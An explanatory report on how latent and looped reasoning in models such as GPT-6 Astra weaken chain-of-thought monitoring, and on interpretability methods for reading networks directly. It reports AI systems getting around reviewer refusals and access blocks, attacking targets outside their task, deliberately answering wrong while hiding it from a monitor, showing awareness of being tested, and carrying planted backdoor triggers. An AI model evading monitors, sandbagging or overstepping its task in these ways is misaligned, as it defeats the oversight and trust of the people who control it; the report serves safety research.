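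While the model generates a token, information moves only up through the layers. Each layer can use the internal numbers computed for earlier tokens, but only those from the layers below it. The top layer's result can therefore reach the bottom layer only as a written token. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text to a scratchpad, where the model writes down one result and reads it back in for the next step. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can handle has to go through the text, where people can read it.

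Latent reasoning removes this bottleneck. In the version that Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) study in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, the model feeds the last layer's vector back in as the next input at each reasoning step, instead of choosing a token. It then writes its answer in ordinary text. This takes fewer steps than written reasoning, but leaves no reasoning text for a monitor to read.

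### A looped transformer, step by step

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, keeps the written tokens but does more work between them:

1. The network turns the latest token into a vector.
2. The vector passes through a block of layers.
3. The output goes back to the start of the block, and the same layers process it again with the same weights.
4. After a set number of passes, the network turns the result into probabilities for the next token.
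5. The model writes a token and the process starts again.

If F layers run once and B layers run T times, the effective depth is

F + T × B.

ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small public model, has 48 layers and normally runs all of them four times. This gives it an effective depth of 192 layers with the weights of 48, according to *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026).

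Suppose a model can look up one person's manager in a list in one pass, and is asked who Ann's manager's manager's manager is. If it makes one pass per token, it has to write down the first two names to get to the third. With three passes per token, it can write the third name immediately, though it could still write out all three.

The commercial attraction of looped transformers is their lower cost. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) mentions studies in which they matched ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power.

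### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI tests monitorability by giving a second model a record of what Astra did and asking, for example, whether Astra cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% gets 0.72, while one that flags everything gets 0.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty, and it narrowed when Astra wrote more. But on two of the tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative even when it was long. The testers had added something to the task that shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra wrote down looked unrelated to it. Monitors that saw only actions did somewhat better on Astra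 than on Sol, while those that saw everything generally did worse.

OpenAI also measured controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its own chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model that can control the form of its reasoning may also be able to control what that reasoning reveals. When OpenAI told the models to get questions wrong on purpose and avoid detection, a monitor reading only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of Sol's.

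The main reassurance comes from longer tasks. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that took it at least 1,000 tokens to solve and told it to work on them secretly while writing software. A monitor with full access detected the hidden work every time. Astra therefore seems able to hide only the reasoning it can do without writing, but the amount it can do that way has increased a lot.

Researchers express a model's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on competition mathematics with no written reasoning and got a horizon of 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that the figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the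 problems in training. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer customers a setting that turns reasoning off.

### Better behaviour scores

The same document reports large improvements in how Astra behaves:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access block | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
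| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work, without rules on asking first | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because the monitor based its flags partly on the models' chains of thought. A model that wrote less incriminating text would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. The planted-target test doesn't have this weakness because it depends on what the model attacked.

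Astra may also have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Its written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of its samples at one high reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra either way. Evaluators know about this problem only because Astra wrote its suspicions down. If a later model had the same suspicions but didn't write them down, its test results would seem more reliable than they were.

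AISI's results were less favorable. In simulated security challenges where internet access appeared to be on by accident, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500.

### Was the architecture to blame?

Two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* He had led an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face, and said he could not have investigated it nearly as well without the models' chains of thought.

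Several researchers who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Even if OpenAI goes no further, competitors might add more loops until hardly any reasoning appears as text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn reports that Pachocki and colleagues said OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to greater intelligence. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had himself co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report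 on monitorability.

OpenAI's published evidence supports only part of this reply. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, but it does not say the same about Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. Two months later, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without a chain of thought if they are better at predicting text, and also after some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. Greater ability is therefore a cause, but architecture can contribute too.

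Astra still writes a chain of thought, which AISI found compressed but generally understandable. Very little about Astra's architecture is confirmed. Davies and Bearman, whose account runs to October 2026, write that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the looped design, in which some layers run more than once, and the machine-learning writer Raschka treats it as a rumour. Without knowing how many layers repeat, or how often, outsiders can't calculate how much computation the design would add.

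### Measuring work without written reasoning

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, measured how quickly models are getting better at solving problems without a chain of thought. It assembled several dozen benchmarks, from arithmetic and sudoku to spotting sabotage in code, and estimated how long people would need for the problems. The models usually had to answer with a single token. A model's 50% horizon is the length of problem, measured in human time, that it solves half the time. In the best fit to models from 2019 to April 2026, this horizon doubled about every 373 days. GPT-5.5 reached 3.0 minutes.

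*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same authors, cites their earlier median forecast that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. It estimates Astra's horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 24 takes three doublings, or just over three years at the old rate, but Astra came out about five months after the data ended.

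The new estimate is rough because the test has become too easy. Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The method fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Astra on the single-token tasks, h came out at 150 minutes and k at only 0.276. With those values, success falls from 80% on one-minute tasks to 50% on tasks of two and a half hours. On such a flat curve, a small change in the scores moves the halfway point by hours.

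The authors therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimated horizon to 19 minutes. A reader objected that Astra might well solve half of any real tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. That seems safer, particularly because results on individual benchmarks range from 15 seconds for one kind of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for a monitoring task.

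Astra improved most on questions that need a chain of lookups, like the one about Ann's managers. GPT-5.5 got 63% on these and Astra got 100%, with up to ten lookups in a row. On sudoku the score only rose from 25% to 31%. More looping should help with chains of lookups, but so should a better or deeper ordinary network, so we can't tell from these scores what OpenAI built.

In another experiment, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* added the numbers 1 to 500 after each question, and Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so they apparently helped only by giving the network more positions at which to calculate. A long passage of text can therefore help a model reach an answer without describing how the model reached it.

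### Experiments on smaller models

Wang and colleagues changed only the number of loops in two public Ouro models. They included a hint in each question, told the model not to mention it, and measured how often a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the model had used it. When the smaller model went from four loops to eight, the monitor's score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% in science and from 54.4% to 43.6% in engineering. The other five sets of questions showed no such consistent decline. The researchers also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor.

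Ferreira and colleagues also used hints, but compared written with latent reasoning. A monitor's ability to detect reliance on the hint depended more on the task and on access to the network's internal activity than on whether the reasoning was written or latent. In mathematics, the written steps helped the monitor because they often didn't lead to the hinted answer. They helped less on everyday questions, where several explanations can support the same answer.

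Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing vectors from one round to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on its opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of dependent calculations a model can do without producing something people can interpret. The limit is 608,016 operations, 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model DiffusionGemma came from.

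But the vectors were mostly readable. When the researchers kept only the tokens with a probability above 3%, the model did just as well on benchmarks. Most of these tokens were guesses at the final words or close to them. If they count as readable, the ratio falls from 28.6 to 1.1. The two models were also about equally easy to monitor. Engels and colleagues attribute this partly to the architecture, which builds each vector by blending the vectors for likely words. They warn that a different design or a lot of training on outcomes could make the vectors much harder to read.

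These results are evidence that internal reasoning is not automatically unreadable, but they are much weaker evidence about Astra. The Ouro models have at most 2.6 billion weights, and those in the latent-reasoning study were even smaller, so none of them could do mathematics that would take a person 30 minutes before they started writing.

### Five conditions and what companies report

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for useful chain-of-thought monitoring and one thing developers should disclose about each. They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and gave all three the same marks.

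| Condition | What to disclose | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read the text | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| The text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation the model did | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | Partial |
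| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour it misses | Partial |
| Reading the text adds something to watching actions | Detection rates with and without the text | Full |

The conditions must all hold, so even a perfect monitor is little help if the model doesn't write its reasoning down. Astra's results bear most directly on the first condition. Faithfulness can fail in different ways, so it needs several tests. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the text mentions the hint. The text may also only provide room for calculation, as the counting numbers did for Astra. To test for that, researchers alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

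Even with full disclosure, the companies are hard to compare because they use different tasks and definitions. Anthropic reported that controllability had risen slightly in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind called monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" but described its reasoning as still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman want outside evaluators to repeat the audit with access to the raw reasoning.

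Greenblatt and two colleagues have proposed that companies also publish externally verified figures for opaque serial depth, along with a policy on which architectures they would consider a threat to monitoring. Because opaque serial depth depends on the hand-written architecture and not on the trained weights, an auditor could calculate it before training starts. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan go further and would have developers show that any move away from written reasoning does not make a model harder to monitor.

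OpenAI reported that Astra had become less monitorable and released the model the same day. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to prevent such declines. OpenAI has promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but, as Gizmodo noted, it didn't define the limit.

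## Trained networks that people can partly read

If models write down less of their reasoning, people will need other ways to find out what a network is doing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the network's weights and internal activity, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela's chess network. This is hard with ordinary networks because one unit usually has many unrelated functions and one concept is usually spread over many units, an overlap called superposition. Researchers can train a network in a way that discourages superposition, or try to untangle an ordinary network after training.

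### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took the first approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, the software keeps only the weights furthest from zero in each table and sets the rest to zero. If the limit were two weights, a table holding 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7.

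Training starts with every weight allowed to be nonzero and gradually lowers the share that can be. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit can then exchange information with only a few others, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept across many units. Like DeepSeek's limit on its mixing tables, this is a hand-written constraint on trained numbers. It guarantees that most weights are zero, but people still have to check whether the remaining ones make sense.

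### How one circuit closes a string

A Python string has to close with the same kind of quote that opened it, single or double. To find the part of a network that handles this, Gao and colleagues froze units at their average activity and looked for the smallest set of unfrozen units that could still do the task. Researchers call such a set, together with its connections, a circuit. This one has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a point at which the network reads, computes or writes a number.

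1. When the network reads an opening quote, one unit becomes positive, whichever kind of quote it is.
2. A second unit becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. When the string is due to end, an attention head looks back for the place where the first unit was active and copies the value of the second unit from there.
4. A positive value makes a double quote more likely, and a negative value makes a single quote more likely.

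After `print("hello`, for example, the head finds the opening quote and copies a positive number, and the network then closes the string with a double quote. Anyone can follow these steps, which use the network's actual weights rather than a simplified stand-in.

To check each circuit, the researchers froze everything outside it and found that the network still did the task. When they removed only the circuit, the network did the task badly. But they explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

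### Size, ability and cost

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense networks that were about equally good at predicting Python code. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller.

Removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the network worse at predicting code. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved this trade-off. But the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and no public successor seems to have gone much further.

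The main obstacle is that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading ones. They suggest either building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, in the hope that larger networks use the same kinds of circuit, or building one that covers a single important behaviour, such as deception.

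### One weight at a time

The string-closing circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights might do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could cover everything a weight is used for.

Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python function to identify those places, and software tested the function on new text. For example, one weight in a network trained on stories affected its predictions mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

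Suppose the network's average error is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If the error falls to 2.002 when the software restores the weight only where the description applies, the description accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. If the error falls only to 2.009 when the software instead restores the weight everywhere else, those places account for 10%. The score is the lower of the first percentage and 100% minus the second. Here those are 80% and 90%, so the score is 80%. A description needs a score of at least 75%, and it can't apply to more than half of the text. The strictest test repeats this on ten fresh pieces of text.

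| Network | Non-zero weights that passed the strictest test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network, trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Sparse network, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense network of the same design, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best network, about 85% of the weights that do anything failed the test. A description that passes identifies only the cases where a weight matters. People still need something like the string-closing circuit to explain what the weight does in those cases.

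### Reading an ordinary network after training

In an existing network, researchers usually start by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something a person can name. They train a second network to rewrite the first one's activity as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built a "replacement model", in which trained features replace some of the original layers. They then drew attribution graphs, each of which traces how features affected each other and the answer for a particular prompt. They tested the method on an 18-layer language model, and a companion paper applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

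Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the capital of" with "France", and the graph shows a feature for Paris between the prompt and the answer. A researcher can test this by turning down the Paris feature, turning up one for Rome, and running the model again. If the answer changes to "Italy", the graph is probably right about that step. Anthropic has released tools that let anyone run such tests on models with public weights.

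According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the work, the largest replacement model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. Even when the two models agree, they may have reached the answer in different ways, so researchers test the graph on the original model. Gao and colleagues add that the method doesn't fully explain which tokens attention heads attend to, and that its connections are so noisy that researchers have to trace one prompt at a time.

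### Turning networks back into code

A more ambitious goal is to replace the trained network with a program that does the same thing. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, works like this:

1. It trains networks of different sizes and keeps the smallest that makes no mistakes in testing.
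2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. It looks for whole numbers or bits hidden in the numbers the network carries forward. If these are always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, for instance, they equal 1.5 × k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the network may be storing k.
4. It searches for the simplest formulas that turn each step's values into the next, and writes them out in Python.

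From a network that had learned to add binary numbers, it produced a short program that starts at the lowest digit and keeps track of a carry. At each position, the program outputs 1 if an odd number of the two digits and the carry are 1. It carries 1 to the next position if at least two of them are 1. Here it adds 3 (011 in binary) and 1 (001):

| Position | Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Carry | Output | Next carry |
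|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 100 in binary, which is 4. Children learn this method at school, and the network learned it from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues also used a program verifier to prove that the extracted code adds any binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the code, so the network could still make mistakes on inputs where nobody has compared its output with the code's.

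MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30. The researchers had already dropped every task their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS failed to recover a program from almost half of the networks that worked. Sometimes the hidden numbers were too noisy to convert into exact integers. In other cases, such as finding the most common digit, the network used quantities that vary continuously, which MIPS can't handle.

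Step 2 makes the code much easier to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without this step produced lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With the step, it produced a program that stored the last five numbers and added them up. The first version is also code, but a reader can learn very little from it, as with FunSearch's c14.

Researchers have since extended the idea to small transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes a method that rewrites the whole network as an enormous program, then removes the parts that don't affect the result and replaces others with standard operations. One network that finds the most frequent character in a string became a two-line program, in which one line counts the characters and the other picks the highest count. In four simple tasks, the short programs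 kept more than 90% of the network's performance.

The method usually worked on networks that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training, and failed on those that couldn't. The networks it failed on may have learned many special cases instead of a general algorithm, in which case there was no short program to find.

A proposal from May 2026 avoids some of this work by starting with code. Its designer built a programming language whose programs compile into the same kind of calculations as a neural network. People can train the compiled version and write the new numbers back into the source, which then reproduces the trained network's behaviour almost exactly. So far this works only for particular numbers in particular programs. Anyone can check that the source and the network match without knowing what any variable stands for, so a match doesn't show that anyone understands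 the program.

### A network that was easy to read

One of the most complete readings of a network in 2026 involved weights not produced by training. Researchers at MIT reported in November that GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small network in a single reply, without running any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated and extended the work during a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute in London.

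For the video game Breakout, in which a paddle has to catch a bouncing ball, Astra used only 815 of 20,486 available weights. The researchers separately gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 those weights and the game's rules and code, and asked each to write an equivalent Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The programs show that two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the network ignores the bricks.

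Networks trained in the usual way were much harder to read. Goworek and colleagues trained one to play Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits a mole by walking up to it and then choosing to do nothing. From the weights, Astra identified the game and its three-by-three grid of holes, but inferred incorrectly that the player collected moles by stepping on them. The layout is fairly easy to see in the first layer because weights attached to squares where nothing ever happened stay small, and a person can also see it in a simple heatmap. The effect of each action is harder to find.

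So a table of weights can be readable if a person or a model wrote it from a plan. This supports the view from the debate over Cyc that the format matters less than what it has to represent. Nobody has such a plan for most of what people want neural networks to do. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network was right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with an average picture of each digit was right 82% of the time, and a trained network of the same size was right 97% of the time.

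### Predicting a mistake

Predicting what a network will do next is harder than explaining an answer after the fact, and Gao and colleagues have a good example of prediction. One of their circuits determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

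An average is a poor way to count. Suppose each opening bracket scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Average | Network writes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 opening bracket in 10 tokens | 0.10 | One bracket | One |
| 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens | 0.20 | Two brackets | Two |
| 2 opening brackets in 40 tokens | 0.05 | One bracket | Two |

The researchers therefore expected the network to fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also got it to write two brackets after a simple list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment further up. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so studying the sparse network had revealed a weakness in models whose inner workings nobody had analyzed.

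Gao and colleagues therefore understood this circuit well enough to predict its mistakes. But it is one small circuit in a small network, and its main components have 283 connections to the rest of it. They think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

### Changing one behaviour

To change an ordinary (dense) network, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each network's activity into the other's. They gave the dense network a string that opened with a double quote, changed the sparse network's unit for quote type, and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. The effect was weaker for a similar change meant to make the dense network write a colon after `return True`, as if the line began with `while`.

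Anyone making such an edit also has to know what else it changes. Even in the sparse network, the four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may matter for other text, so editing one of these components could affect behaviour unrelated to quotes. A weight that passes Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test can still have up to a quarter of its effect in places its description doesn't cover.

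The side effects are easier to see in ordinary networks. The adjustment that made Leela's network less cautious, for example, also made it fail some puzzles it had solved before. Edits can also succeed for unintended reasons. The MIT researchers reported that Astra had improved a small Qwen model's mathematics results by editing its weights. Goworek and colleagues cite a critic who found that the edit mainly stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly, and that the gain shrank sharply when people changed how the model picks its words.

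### Decisions about deployed models

Inspection would be especially useful for finding a hidden fault before anyone uses a model. Goworek and colleagues tested this with pairs of small language models. In each pair, one model had learned to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger word. Astra could read the weights but not run any code.

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
|---|---|
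| A model with the fault mixed in throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| A model with the fault added afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| A set of added weights that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| A set of added weights with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32, or 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

The second result is weak evidence, because guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time. Guessing would get 23 or more out of 32 only about 1% of the time. Astra never found a trigger or worked out what a faulty model would do. In the first row, it relied on some rarely used tokens that looked trained in one model and untouched in the other. It took them for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. An auditor with Astra's answers might know which of two models to distrust, provided one of them was clean, but would not know why.

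Companies use internal evidence about much larger models, mostly to answer narrower questions. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team says it has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks into understandable parts. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on outside systems, and needed to know what the models had represented internally when they acted.

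Nobody can yet approve a large model by reading it, so companies argue from several kinds of indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) that nobody has noticed. It bases this on the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of how they behave. The report also lists ways this conclusion could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that the overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

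METR, which measures time horizons, reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

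The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not examine the models' weights itself. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither. METR's agreement depends mostly on what the models can't do, so it will be weaker evidence as models become more capable, unless people get better at inspecting them.
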